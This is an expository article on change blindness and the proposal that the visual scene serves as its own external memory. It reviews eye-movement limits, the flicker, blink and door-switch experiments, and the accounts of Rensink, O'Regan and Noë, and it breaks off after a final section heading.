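# Change blindness and the idea that the world serves as its own outside memory

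## The puzzle of seeing a detailed world through a limited eye

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large visible change in a scene when a blink, an eye movement or a flicker of the screen hides the moment of change. The change is obvious once someone points it out, and most people find it hard to believe they missed it. Psychologists began to study such failures in the 1950s with patterns of dots, and since the mid-1990s they have also used photographs, films and live conversations. The results bear on how much of a scene the brain retains while a person looks at it. O'Regan (1992), in *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception*, suggested treating the scene as a kind of external memory store, which a person consults by looking. On this proposal, the feeling of taking in a rich scene all at once is a kind of illusion. Both the experiments and the proposal relate to an older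 puzzle about how people see a detailed world through a limited eye.

### What the eye takes in

The human eye resolves fine detail only around the centre of gaze. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, has a small central region called the fovea, where the cones (the receptors for daylight and colour) are most densely packed. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) report in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* that cone density drops more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees. Herwig (2015), in *Transsaccadic integration and perceptual continuity*, puts the region of detailed vision at about two degrees of visual angle, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length.

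Away from the centre of the visual field, people lose track of individual objects, their shapes and their exact positions, and objects that stand close together make one another hard to recognise. People see something closer to a texture there, and Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020), in *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, reject the comparison with a blurred photograph. A reader who fixes on one word can tell that there is print all around it but cannot read the line four rows down.

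The eye has to move to see anything else sharply. It makes fast jumps, called saccades, and pauses between them in fixations. The review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* reports that people typically make about three saccades a second, each lasting 20 to 50 milliseconds, with fixations of 200 to 300 milliseconds in between. Melcher and Colby, in *Trans-saccadic perception* (2008), put the daily total at about 150,000 saccades.

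During each jump the image sweeps across the retina, but nobody sees the smear. As *Comparing masking and habituation roles in saccadic omission of stimuli* (2026) points out, people have difficulty seeing their own eyes move in a mirror. Researchers call the drop in sensitivity around a jump saccadic suppression, and they still disagree about what causes it. On a passive account, the clear images before and after the jump mask the brief smear between them. On an active account, the visual areas receive a copy of the command to the eye muscles and treat the self-made motion differently. The two may well work together. In *Saccadic suppression enhances saliency of ecologically relevant stimuli*, Soto, Thomas and colleagues (2026) found that suppression in zebrafish starts in the retina's output cells and that motor signals then strengthen it in the brain.

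So the eye takes in a series of glimpses, each sharp only across a thumb's width, with short gaps between them. Yet the whole room looks steady and detailed. The text around a fixated word does not look blurred, and the pattern on a wall does not seem to lose detail toward the edges of view.

The eye moves too slowly for the impression of a detailed world to come from looking directly at everything. A monitor 40 centimetres wide, seen from 80 centimetres, spans about 28 degrees by 21. Covering that area with patches two degrees across takes at least 187 fixations, or about a minute at three a second, and the monitor is a small part of the room. People also don't try to look at everything. Beatson and colleagues describe recordings of someone making a peanut butter sandwich, in which nearly all fixations land on the jar, the knife, the bread or the hands. Large parts of the kitchen are never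 looked at directly, yet the impression of a complete kitchen forms almost at once.

### The picture in the head

The traditional solution is that seeing consists of building an accurate and detailed internal model of the scene from the poor images on the retina. *Beyond the Grand Illusion* (Noë, Pessoa and Thompson, 2000) calls this the reconstructionist view. Its usual representative is the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982. The internal model would store most of the visible detail of the whole scene, and the brain would have to assemble it over many fixations.

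According to Noë and colleagues, people reach this view by inferring that if experience has a feature the retinal signal lacks, some process in the brain must add it. Their simplest case is the blind spot, the patch of each retina where the optic nerve leaves and there are no receptors. Nobody sees a hole there, even with one eye closed. People infer that the brain must fill the hole with the surrounding colour, but it could also just ignore the missing signals. If nothing in the brain represents a gap, there is no gap to fill. They grant that there is strong evidence for active filling-in in certain cases, but object that theorists assumed it was necessary before anyone had checked whether it happens.

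Eye movements lead to the same inference on a larger scale. We see in successive glimpses but experience one continuous scene, so something must join the glimpses together. The most literal version of this idea, which Herwig traces to McConkie and Rayner in 1976, is a buffer that fuses successive glimpses. The image from each fixation arrives in retinal coordinates, which shift every time the eye moves. The buffer would convert each image to the coordinates of the outside world and lay it over the earlier ones, like transparent photographs of a landscape stacked so that the hills line up.

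### Testing the fusion of glances

If such a buffer exists, a viewer who is shown half of a pattern before a saccade and the other half after it, at the right place in the world, should see the whole pattern. Juttner and Rohler (1993), in *Lateral information transfer across saccadic eye movements*, describe the standard test. The experimenter shows twelve dots from a five-by-five grid off to one side. The viewer's eyes jump to that spot, and during the jump twelve other dots replace the first twelve. One position stays empty throughout, and the viewer has to say which one. This is easy if the viewer fuses the two glances, because the combined grid has a single hole. A viewer who kept only the second glance would face thirteen empty positions and guess right about once in thirteen tries.

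Jonides, Irwin and Yantis (1982), in *Integrating visual information from successive fixations*, reported evidence for a memory image that lines up successive glimpses in space and adds them together. But the phosphor of a cathode-ray screen keeps glowing briefly after the picture is switched off, so some of the adding could have happened on the screen instead of in the viewer's head. Juttner and Rohler list the 1982 experiment among those affected by this afterglow. In 1983 several groups, including the same three researchers, published further tests and found no evidence that glimpses are fused.

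Experiments with other materials gave the same result. O'Regan and Lévy-Schoen split strings of letters into two sets of line segments, each meaningless alone, and showed one set before the saccade and the other after. Viewers could not combine them into letters. *Transsaccadic Memory and Integration During Real-World Object Perception*, later published in *Psychological Science*, reported a version with drawings of real objects, in which one set of an object's contours was replaced by the complementary set during the saccade. Participants noticed the switch inconsistently at best, and it did not affect how they identified the object. In reading, too, an experimenter can change the case of the letters during a saccade without affecting the reader, as long as the word stays the same. A buffer that stacked images would have produced overlapping capitals and small letters. In 2008 Melcher and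 Colby wrote that it was widely accepted that the visual system does not fuse patterns across saccades.

Some visual information does carry over from one fixation to the next. Herwig reviews two experiments from 2015 in which viewers moved their eyes to a striped patch and then judged its tilt. When the patch leaned slightly left before the saccade and slightly right after it, they saw a tilt in between. The perceived tilt was close to an average of the two views, weighted by their reliability (the reciprocal of variance). If the view after landing is three times as reliable as the peripheral one, the perceived tilt should fall three quarters of the way toward it. So the brain does combine information about a feature of the object it is about to look at. This falls far short of a detailed picture of the room, and the original puzzle remains. Such a picture would explain why the scene seems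 seamless, but researchers found no sign of one in the experiments with dot grids.

### Two memories and two kinds of blindness

Over short intervals, visual memory relies on two stores of very different sizes. Iconic memory is a large store of what a person has just seen, and it fades within a fraction of a second. Visual working memory, often called visual short-term memory, is a small store that holds visual information for current use. Enns (2008), in *Visual Experience and Immediate Memory*, describes the capacity as virtually limitless for about 200 milliseconds and as three or four objects after that. People can remember several features of each object, such as its size, colour and shape. Experimenters typically measure working memory by asking people to detect changes between two patterns separated by a blank of up to a few seconds. There is some dispute over whether holding very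 precise detail reduces the number of objects further.

Iconic memory lasts two hundred milliseconds, several times longer than a saccade, so it could in principle be the buffer that the fusion hypothesis needs. But people fail to combine the two halves of a pattern across a saccade, which counts against it. Working memory lasts across many saccades but is far too small to hold the details of a kitchen.

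Change blindness is easy to confuse with inattentional blindness, the failure to report an unexpected object in plain view while attention is on something else. For example, a pedestrian watching whether an oncoming car will stop may not see a friend waving from the opposite pavement. Inattentional blindness can occur even when nothing about the object changes. Rensink (2009), in *Attention*, gives an example of change blindness from the cinema. Early in the twentieth century, film editors discovered that when the hero left on one side of the screen and another character entered on the other, viewers often missed a blatant change of costume made while their eyes swept across. The viewers may well have been looking at the costume before and after the change without noticing that it was different.

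Rensink distinguishes inattentional blindness, the failure to see something that is there, from change blindness, the failure to see one state turn into another. Presence and change can vary separately. When two pictures alternate on a screen, speeding up the alternation increases the number of changes, but each picture is still shown half the time.

Expectation also affects inattentional blindness and change blindness differently. People who know that an extra object may appear usually find it, so the critical trial in an inattentional blindness experiment works properly only once per person. Warning people of a change, and even letting them practise, helps much less. It is also harder to rule out forgetting in an inattentional blindness experiment, because people are asked about the object a few seconds later and may have seen it and lost it. In many change experiments, the viewer presses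 a button the moment the change becomes visible, which leaves almost no time to see it and forget it.

### Four claims in the dispute

Writers on change blindness have drawn at least four conclusions from it, often in the same paragraph:

- The brain stores little of a scene.
- Visual experience at any moment contains little detail.
- People are wrong about how much detail their experience contains (the grand illusion hypothesis).
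- Experience depends on access to the scene and not on a stored copy of it.

These claims are separate, and someone can accept the one about storage and deny the rest. Suppose a person stands in front of a full bookshelf and looks at one red spine. Light from the whole shelf reaches the retina and drives activity in the visual parts of the brain. If this activity carries the colours and rough shapes of a hundred books, but is gone a fraction of a second after the eyes move on, leaving just the general look of the shelf and three or four particular spines, then the brain has stored very little.

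A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a given conscious experience. If the short-lived activity is the correlate of seeing the shelf, the experience has a hundred coloured books in it for as long as the activity lasts, so it is not sparse. A person who reports seeing a whole shelf of coloured books is then right about their own experience. The experience depends on what is going on in the head at that moment, and the same activity would bring the same experience even if the shelf were not there to be consulted. Whether brains work like this is an open question, but the account is consistent, which is enough to show that poor storage does not by itself make experience poor, mistaken or dependent on the shelf.

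People in the debate combine the claims differently. In 1992, O'Regan combined the idea of an outside memory with the claim that the richness of what we see is an illusion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, as Beatson and colleagues present his view, holds that we mistake the availability of detail for its presence. We suppose that we were already seeing the titles at the end of the shelf because a flick of the eyes would reveal them. Noë and colleagues agree that the brain probably lacks a detailed model and that the world is there to be explored, but they deny the illusion. A person in front of the shelf believes that the shelf is detailed, which it is. Anyone who holds their gaze still will also admit that the books at the edge look less clear than the one in the middle, so ordinary people never held the belief that the illusion requires. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*,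 which O'Regan and Noë published in 2001, states the claim about access most boldly: "Activity in internal representations does not generate the experience of seeing."

A missed change alone cannot establish even the claim about storage. Rensink points out that change blindness concerns transitions, so it cannot settle how much unchanging information a viewer may have built up. Noë and colleagues add a similar caveat to their own reading of the evidence, since the visual system might form detailed representations but fail to make them available to memory or speech. Someone who does not notice that a book has gone from the shelf may have kept no record of it, or may have kept one and never compared it with the current view.

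## How a large change goes unseen

A person can find out that a book is gone from a shelf by seeing it disappear, or by remembering it and noticing that it is no longer there. Most experiments on change blindness keep people from seeing the change happen, so they have to compare what they see now with what they remember.

### How people normally notice a change

When something in view moves, vanishes or changes colour, the light from that spot changes abruptly. This brief local signal, called a transient, draws the viewer's attention to the spot. In an otherwise still scene, nothing else produces a transient, so attention reaches the right place almost at once.

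O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues (2000), in *Picture Changes During Blinks*, separate knowing that something changed from knowing what changed. Suppose someone looking at a street scene has so far attended to a cyclist, a dog and a shop sign. If the dog vanishes, the transient draws their attention to an empty patch of pavement, and they can say what has gone because they remember a dog there. If a drainpipe they never attended to vanishes, their attention goes to a bare wall, and they know that something happened but may be unable to say what. Sometimes the transient itself gives enough information to identify the change. A drainpipe that jumps sideways sets off motion detectors, so the viewer may see it move without any record of where it was before.

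Now suppose the whole screen goes blank for a moment just as the drainpipe vanishes. Every edge in the picture disappears and comes back, so there are transients everywhere and the drainpipe's doesn't stand out. The viewer has to go through the scene piece by piece, holding a few things in mind across each blank and checking whether they have changed. They will miss a change to anything else.

### The flicker experiments

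The best-known method for producing change blindness arose because a laboratory lacked equipment, as Rensink recounts in *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen* (2018). At a conference in Vancouver in the early 1990s, he heard John Grimes, a student at the University of Illinois, report that people miss large changes to photographs made during a saccade. Changing a picture mid-saccade took cameras running at 1,000 frames a second, which Rensink's laboratory could not afford. Nissan funded the laboratory to study driving, and Rensink suspected that the effect was linked to accidents in which drivers look straight at a car or a pedestrian and still hit it.

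Around a saccade, the retina receives a clear image, a smear, and another clear image. He thought a blank screen between two pictures would crudely imitate the smear. He hoped it would delay people in noticing the change by a second or so, but the first colleague to try it stared at the flickering picture for much longer.

In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) used 48 colour photographs of real scenes. Each had an altered copy in which one thing had a different colour or position, or was present in only one of the two versions. The computer showed the original for 240 milliseconds, a grey blank for 80, the original again and another blank, then did the same with the altered copy. The picture switched every 640 milliseconds for up to a minute. Ten people took part in each experiment. They knew that something would change, had practised on examples of every type of change,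 and could look wherever they liked. They pressed a key when they saw the change and then described it. Only 1.2 per cent of their answers were wrong.

The experimenters also wanted to know whether it mattered how important the changed object was to the scene. They had five other people briefly describe each scene. An object counted as a central interest if at least three of the five mentioned it, and as a marginal interest if none did. The changes to central and marginal objects were about equally strong in brightness and colour. The marginal changes covered a somewhat larger area, averaging 22 square degrees compared with 18 for the central ones.

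On average, people needed 17.1 alternations, or 10.9 seconds, to find a marginal change and 7.3 alternations, or 4.7 seconds, to find a central one. In some pictures they searched through more than 80 alternations, about 50 seconds, for a change that was obvious once they had seen it. When the experimenters took out the blanks, people found the same changes in 1.4 alternations, or 0.9 seconds, whether they were central or marginal. In one picture, a railing behind some people shifts by three degrees, more than the width of a thumb at arm's length, and viewers took 10.4 seconds to notice. In another, a helicopter moves about as far, and they took 2.6 seconds.

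These times are roughly what a piecemeal search would produce. Earlier experiments with brief displays of letters and simple figures suggested that people can monitor four or five items at once. If a photograph held a hundred things worth checking, and a viewer checked four at each alternation, a full pass would take 25 alternations, and the viewer would find the change after about 13 on average, or eight seconds. The figure of a hundred is a guess, but a search of this kind should clearly take seconds, whereas viewers notice a change in under a second when a transient marks it.

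Rensink and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the viewers had simply lacked time to take the pictures in. Earlier work had suggested that it takes about 400 milliseconds to fix a picture in memory, and each display in the first experiment lasted only 240. This time they also showed the picture during the blank between its two identical showings, so that it stayed up for 560 milliseconds without a break and blanks remained only where the picture changed. Viewers did no better, apart from a small speed-up for marginal changes that was not statistically significant.

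The third experiment tested whether the flicker made things hard to see. A word or two appeared on the screen for three seconds before each trial. In one version the words always named the thing that was going to change, and in another they were right only half the time. People found the change much faster after a correct cue. Wrong cues slowed them slightly, though not reliably. If the flicker had made the railing hard to see, the word "railing" would not have helped much. When the cue was always right, people found central and marginal changes about equally fast, which is evidence against the idea that they otherwise found central changes faster because central objects had more eye-catching colours or edges.

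### Saccades and blinks

The flicker was meant as a stand-in for Grimes's method. In Grimes's experiment, as Simons (2000) explains in *Current Approaches to Change Blindness*, people studied photographs for a later memory test. They knew that details might change and that they should report any changes they saw. Simons and Levin report in *Change blindness* that viewers did not notice when two men exchanged hats of different colours, and only half noticed when two cowboys on a bench exchanged heads. Overall, viewers missed nearly 70 per cent of the changes made during a saccade.

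This famous result went a surprisingly long time without a direct replication. *Change detection and saccades* reports one, run with new pictures at the University of Florida and at Lingnan University in Hong Kong. According to an earlier conference report on the project, *Detecting changes in visual scenes during saccades*, by Odegaard, Lee and colleagues, the first experiment used 42 people and 100 pictures, half of which changed during a saccade. Participants missed about half of the changes. That is fewer than Grimes found, but the pictures were different, so the gap doesn't mean much. Participants missed more changes when they did not look back at the changed object. In a second experiment, they were better at noticing changes that altered the meaning of the scene or made it incongruous.

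In *The Role of Fixation Position in Detecting Scene Changes Across Saccades* (1999), John Henderson and Andrew Hollingworth deleted or rotated an object while the viewer's eyes were moving. People were generally better at detecting the change the closer their gaze was to it. Sometimes they missed it at first and noticed only when their eyes returned to the spot.

Blinks hide changes too. They last 100 to 200 milliseconds, several times longer than a saccade, and people blink 20 to 30 times a minute. O'Regan and colleagues showed ten new viewers the 48 pictures from the flicker experiments, tracked their eyes, and switched the picture at each blink. If a viewer had found nothing after 15 blinks or 48 seconds, the computer made the change while the viewer's eyes were open. Viewers usually caught central changes at the first blink. For marginal changes, the most common outcome was finding nothing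 until the change happened with their eyes open.

The eye recordings partly explain this. Viewers kept returning to the same few places, even while searching for a change that could be anywhere, and never looked directly at large parts of the picture. They looked at central objects more often than marginal ones. But they also missed more than 40 per cent of the changes that happened within one degree of where they were looking. When the change was between two and ten degrees away, they noticed about one in ten.

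O'Regan and colleagues conclude that what people see depends on what they are attending to, which may not include everything at the point of gaze. Someone whose eyes rest where the railing passes behind a man's head may be attending to the man rather than the railing. The same idea could explain why, at the point of gaze, viewers caught marginal changes as often as central ones. A viewer who has just looked at a marginal object is probably interested in it for that moment. The drop in detection with distance from the point of gaze could come from the poorer resolution of peripheral vision. It could also come from attention, since the eyes tend to go where attention goes, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

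### Changes in full view

Blanks, blinks and saccades all interrupt the view of the changed object, so they might hide the change by wiping out the viewer's impression of that object more than by distracting the viewer. O'Regan, Rensink and Clark tested this in 1999 with "mudsplashes", a few small patterned shapes that appear on the picture at the moment of the change, like mud hitting a windscreen. None of them covers the object that changes, and a person who knows where to look can see the change happen.

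*Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) reports that people who did not know where to look still had great trouble finding the change, although they needed fewer alternations than with a blank screen. Distraction alone can therefore cause change blindness. Mudsplashes may be less effective than blanks because they leave the object in view, or because a handful of splashes gives the viewer fewer false signals to check than a screen on which every edge flashes.

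Simons and colleagues then removed the distraction as well. In their first experiment, one object, such as the chimney of a house, faded into or out of a photograph over 12 seconds. Nothing else changed, and the participants were searching for the change throughout. Another group saw the original picture for about 11 seconds, a blank for a quarter of a second, and then the altered picture. The researchers repeated the procedure with changes of colour in a second experiment.

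| | Gradual change | Change across a blank | Instant switch, no blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object added or removed | 64% detected | 57% | 97% |
| Colour changed | 31% | 41% | 92% |

For objects, the difference in detection between the gradual change and the blank was too small to be reliable. For colours, people did worse with the gradual change, which they could watch happen, than with the blank. They may have seen less than these figures suggest, because detection meant clicking on the right place, which they could sometimes do by guessing. A group that saw only one picture of each pair and guessed what would change picked the right place 16 per cent of the time for objects and 20 per cent for colours.

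Simons and colleagues suggest that the half-faded objects may have helped a little, since a transparent chimney looks wrong, whereas a wall halfway between red and brown looks normal. They also suspect that people used different strategies. Someone who expects a visible change to catch their attention may not bother to memorise the scene, while someone who knows that a blank is coming will try to. One participant in a pilot study seems to have worked this out, because partway through she began to study the picture at the start, close her eyes, and open them again at the end.

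So change blindness can occur without an interruption. Anyone who attended to the right spot could see a slow fade, but the signal was too weak to draw their attention there. The size of the changed area made no reliable difference.

### Changes to the thing one is attending to

People can miss a change to an object even when they are attending to it. Simons describes a short film in which a soda bottle, the central object in the scene, turns into a box while the camera pans away from the table, and every viewer missed the change. In other films, a different actor takes over the main role at a cut, and nearly two thirds of viewers failed to notice.

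In an experiment published in 1998, Simons and Daniel Levin tested whether people miss large changes during a live conversation as well as in a film, which they only watch. An experimenter with a map stopped pedestrians on the Cornell University campus and asked for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian, blocking the pedestrian's view for about a second. The experimenter took over the back end of the door and walked away with it, while the carrier he replaced stayed and kept asking for directions. The two men wore different clothes, differed in height by about five centimetres and had clearly different voices.

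Seven of the 15 pedestrians reported noticing the change. The rest carried on giving directions, and when asked if anything unusual had happened, most people mentioned only how rude the door carriers were. All seven who noticed were students of roughly the experimenters' age, and those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin guessed that people look at members of their own group as individuals and at others as types. To test this, they dressed the same two experimenters as construction workers and approached 12 students. This time only four reported the switch. When asked directly, three others said they had noticed, but they could not describe any difference between the two men. One student who missed the switch said she had seen just a construction worker.

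The samples were small, and the experimenters noticed the age difference in the first experiment only afterwards. But they designed the second experiment to test their guess, and the result was what they expected. A pedestrian can attend to a person for 15 seconds and take in little more than "construction worker". If another construction worker then replaces him, nothing the pedestrian registered has changed. People can miss a change in an object they are attending to if they haven't attended to the feature that changes.

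People can also miss a change that affects a whole scene. In *Global Transsaccadic Change Blindness During Scene Perception*, viewers saw a photograph as if through a fence, with strips of the scene alternating with grey bars. During certain saccades the strips and bars changed places, hiding everything that had been visible and revealing everything that had been hidden. Viewers often missed even this change, which left the scene the same but altered the visible parts of whatever they were attending to.

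In *A Comparison of Change Blindness in Real-World and On-Screen Viewing*, Attwood, Kennard and colleagues (2018) tested whether people are worse at spotting differences on a screen than in real objects. At the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford, 31 people looked at pairs of nearly identical objects, such as brooches and porcelain bowls, for one second each, turning their head from one to the other. Another 31 saw the same objects on a screen, through a camera worn on the first group's heads. The first group failed to name any difference in 43 per cent of the pairs and the second in 47 per cent, which is not a reliable difference. The experimenters had chosen the viewing time so that people would miss about half the differences, so the rates themselves mean little. Comparing two bowls is also not quite the same as noticing that one bowl has changed. But the result gives no reason to think that change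 blindness is an artefact of looking at screens.

### What Rensink, O'Regan and Clark concluded about storage

In 1997 Rensink and colleagues proposed that people see an object change only while they are focusing attention on it. They also proposed that, without attention, the next thing to appear in the same place overwrites whatever visual memory holds of the object.

Rensink and colleagues based the second proposal on the length of the blank. Iconic memory lasts about 300 milliseconds by their estimate, and the blank lasted only 80. If the old picture had still been in iconic memory when the new one arrived, the shifted railing should have appeared twice, and viewers could have found the change by looking for a doubled railing. Since viewers took ten seconds to find it, the old railing had presumably gone. The researchers also argued from the wrong cues in the third experiment that having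 attended to an object earlier does not help once attention has moved on. That argument is weaker, because a wrong cue directs the viewer to some other object and so hardly tests whether an earlier look at the railing would have helped.

In their abstract, Rensink and colleagues take the results to favour the view that people never build a full and detailed internal picture of their surroundings. This goes well beyond what the experiments measured, which was how long people took to report a difference. People might miss a change because they lose the old picture or fail to compare it with the new one. Simons pointed out in 2000 that they might also take in the first picture and never properly encode the second.

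Rensink now counts some of this among the paper's missteps. He thinks that he and his co-authors should have said only that change blindness can be explained without a buffer that accumulates the contents of successive fixations. They should also have made clear that they never meant to deny that vision contains detailed representations. He thinks each fixation produces a detailed representation, which disappears within a few hundred milliseconds unless attention preserves part of it.

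More of the old picture also seems to survive than the overwriting proposal allows. Ferreira, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *The Blanking Effect on Detecting Changes in Natural Scenes across Saccades*, note that people get much better at detecting changes across a saccade if the screen stays blank for a moment after the eyes land. The 1997 experiments could not show whether the old picture was lost, because Rensink and colleagues asked viewers what was changing but never asked those still searching where the railing had been. Later experimenters did ask people who had missed a change what had been there before.

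## How the world could serve as a memory

If the brain keeps little of a scene from one moment to the next, people must have another source for the detail they use to find their keys, cross roads and know what is on the desk in front of them. O'Regan proposed in 1992 that this source is the scene itself. Earlier theorists had looked for machinery in the brain that makes up for the defects of the eye. O'Regan thought much of this machinery unnecessary, because the scene stays in place and people can look at it again.

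### A question, a look and an answer

A person working at a desk wonders whether there is any coffee left, looks at the mug, and sees that it is empty. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë say it takes about 150 milliseconds to start an eye movement. Including the movement itself, the eyes reach the mug within about a fifth of a second. The person remembers that there is no coffee but may remember nothing about the mug's pattern or which way its handle pointed. If those details matter later, the person can look again.

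O'Regan and Noë compare this with ordinary remembering. A person sitting in an office knows a great deal about their home without thinking about it, and the kitchen or the bedroom comes to mind only when they think about that room. Looking works similarly, except that the person searches the room around them instead of their memory. Until they wonder about the mug, they can't use the fact that it is empty to decide or say anything. The retina and the early visual areas may be processing the mug during that time, but O'Regan and Noë don't count that as seeing it.

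A brain can hold a record of how a desk looked an hour ago, but the desk itself shows only how it looks now. This would explain why people took so long to find the changes in the flickering photographs. A viewer who checks where the railing is will see its current position, both before and after the change. The second look gives no sign that the railing has moved, so the viewer will notice the change only if they remember where it was before.

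When people look things up separately, the answers may also contradict each other, whereas a single stored model would presumably have to be consistent. Smeets and Brenner argue in *The absence of representations causes inconsistencies in visual perception* that some inconsistencies in what people see are easy to understand if people consult the scene only when they need a specific piece of information.

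### The refrigerator light

The whole desk seems to be there at once, so seeing doesn't feel like a series of enquiries. O'Regan and Noë explain this by comparing it to the light in a refrigerator. Every time someone opens the door to check, the light is on. With no other way to find out, they would conclude that it never goes off. Similarly, a person can check whether they are seeing everything in front of them only by attending to each thing in turn, and they see each thing as soon as they attend to it.

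A refrigerator light can seem to be always on because it is on whenever someone opens the door to check. Similarly, looking at a scene to check whether we see it in detail can't distinguish detail that was in experience all along from detail that appears when we look. A light that really did stay on would pass the same test, so someone who believes that experience contains the whole scene can accept the comparison too. The comparison fits what O'Regan wrote in 1992 better than what he and Noë wrote in 2001, because the refrigerator's owner is wrong about the light, whereas O'Regan and Noë deny that ordinary perceivers are wrong about what they see.

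They also use the word "see" in two ways. They write that, in a certain sense, people see only what they are currently processing. Later they write that people do see the whole scene, because a flick of the eye or of attention makes any part of it available. Both statements can be true if the first describes what someone is doing at a given moment and the second describes what that person could do.

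Availability alone would not make a scene vivid. A person standing with their back to a precipice knows it is there and that they can turn round to look, but it feels much less present than when they face it. O'Regan and Noë attribute the difference partly to transients, which alert people to changes and so make them feel that nothing in front of them could change without their knowing. Ordinary memory has no equivalent, so someone who forgets a Latin noun overnight gets no signal that it has gone.

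### What has to be in the head

Transients only show a person where something has just changed. To look up anything else, the person needs some idea of where it is before they look there. They also need to know what to expect in that kind of place and what they are trying to do. Rensink (2000), in *The Dynamic Representation of Scenes*, proposed one way the visual system could supply all this.

To explain why viewers miss changes in a photograph, Rensink proposes that attention binds an object's features together only while it stays on the object. Psychologists had believed that the binding lasts, and that attention gets through 20 to 40 items a second. At that speed, it could cover a hundred items in five seconds at most. If they all stayed bound, a viewer would soon have stored the whole photograph and should easily spot any change.

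On Rensink's account, the early stages of vision constantly produce "proto-objects" across the visual field. These are rough assemblies of edges and surfaces, each covering a small region. They can be quite detailed, but as in the 1997 proposal, whatever appears next in the same place overwrites them. Rensink compares attention to a hand that picks up four to six proto-objects at a time. While attention holds them, they form one coherent object, meaning the visual system treats them as parts of a single thing that persists over time. If the object moves or changes colour, the viewer sees it change. When attention moves elsewhere, the object falls apart into proto-objects again.

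Even for the attended object, the system holds only a brief summary of properties such as its size, overall shape and main colour. This is consistent with how the pedestrians registered "construction worker" but missed the switch to a different man.

In Rensink's account, the visual system holds a coherent representation of only one object at a time, so he has to explain why people feel that they have the whole scene. He compares the visual system to a computer connected to the web. The computer fetches a page when the user asks for it, and if the page arrives quickly enough, the computer seems to contain the entire web. Storing a copy of every site would take an enormous memory, and every change to any site would have to be sent to every computer. Rensink calls the visual equivalent a virtual representation. The visual system forms a detailed representation of an object whenever another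 process needs one, so those processes can work as if every object were represented in detail all the time.

This saves memory but takes time, and it works only under two conditions. The person must need no more than a few objects at any instant, and the detail of any object must be available on request. Rensink thinks that everyday life nearly always meets the first condition, since people grasp one cup or dodge one cyclist at a time and can switch quickly between objects. The second depends on the world, and in 1955 Stroud, whom Rensink quotes, observed that most scenery stays put in steady sunlight, so "the physical object can serve as its own short-term memory". Detail is unavailable when an object is in the dark or behind a closed door, but a person couldn't see the object then anyway.

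To direct attention to the right place, Rensink adds a system that works without focused attention and keeps three kinds of information:

- **Gist**, or what kind of scene this is, such as a harbour or a picnic. People get it within about 120 milliseconds, too little time to attend to more than two or three things, and they can get it from very blurred pictures.
- **Layout**, or where things are, without much about what they look like.
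- **A scene schema**, or long-term knowledge of what such scenes usually contain.

With these, someone who wants to wash a cup in an unfamiliar kitchen can look for a tap above the sink, which is usually under a window, before they have looked at any tap there. Rensink presents the arrangement as a sketch, meant to show that a virtual representation could work in human vision.

Rensink (2000), in *Seeing, sensing, and scrutinizing*, describes evidence that what the visual system picks up depends on the task. In one of his experiments, people searched an array of simple figures for one that was changing. When they were looking for a change of orientation, they searched almost twice as fast through plain lines as through figures made of several lines. When they were looking for a figure that switched between dark and light, its shape made no significant difference. Apparently, the representation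 left out at least some of the geometry when the task didn't require it. Knowledge also matters. In another experiment, people who knew American football well spotted changes in pictures of games faster than others did.

Rensink's system keeps a good deal in the head. It has detailed but short-lived proto-objects, a coherent object, a stable map of where things are and knowledge about scenes, and it lacks only a lasting, detailed picture of everything in view. His boldest claim is that attention leaves almost no visual trace once it has moved on. He described the evidence as mixed on whether visual short-term memory is the same thing as what a person is currently attending to. The world could serve as an outside memory even if attention left more behind, because a person could remember a lot about the objects they had attended to and still find it easier to look again.

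### Seeing as a skill

Rensink still explains seeing an object through a representation of it, even if a temporary one. O'Regan and Noë start from what the perceiver can do. When a person moves, their sensory input changes in regular ways, which O'Regan and Noë call sensorimotor contingencies. In vision, the pattern of light on the retina expands when someone walks forward and goes blank when they blink. In hearing, a blink has no effect, but turning the head changes the delay between the two ears, and stepping toward the source makes the sound louder without changing its pitch. On their view, these differences make seeing feel different from hearing. Many scientists attribute the difference to the nerves and brain areas involved, but O'Regan and Noë object that this doesn't explain why activity in one area should feel visual and activity in another auditory.

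Other contingencies depend on the object. A coin's image narrows to an ellipse as the coin tilts, and walking round a jug brings the handle into view. O'Regan and Noë propose that the visual shape of a thing is the set of all the ways its image would change if the thing or the viewer moved. The brain can learn the laws that these changes follow, though it could not store an infinite set of images.

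A person sees only while they are exploring the world according to such laws and their brain is using its grasp of them. O'Regan and Noë call this grasp mastery, and illustrate it with a missile that tracks an aircraft. If the missile turns left, the target's image shifts right, and if the missile slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system is built to handle these changes, while a broken one may still get the same pictures from its camera but can't use them to follow the target. Human mastery is also mostly practical. Few people could describe how a wall's image distorts as they turn their head, but anyone who puts on glasses with a new prescription notices that something looks wrong.

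According to O'Regan and Noë, people become visually aware of something when they not only exercise mastery but also use it in thinking, planning or speaking. A driver deep in conversation can steer and brake correctly without noticing that the car ahead is red. O'Regan and Noë compare this driver to an automatic pilot. The driver could become aware of the red by, for instance, remarking on the colour. They add that the same requirement would apply to a machine. On this view, awareness comes in degrees, because a thing has many features and only a few of them can influence a person's thoughts and decisions at any moment.

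O'Regan and Noë also use the contingencies to explain why the world doesn't seem to jump with every saccade. They suggest that an object looks still when its image shifts with the eyes' movements as a still object's image should. If someone's eyes moved and the image of the mug did not shift, the mug would not look still. On this view, the brain need not keep track of where the eyes are pointing and correct each image, as the usual explanation holds. The measurements they cite also count against that explanation, because the brain's signal of eye position begins to shift as much as 200 milliseconds before the eyes move and becomes accurate only about a second after they land. By then most people have moved their eyes again two or three times. O'Regan and Noë acknowledge that their account leaves open how people can judge accurately whether something is stationary.

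### How to recognise a straight line in any code

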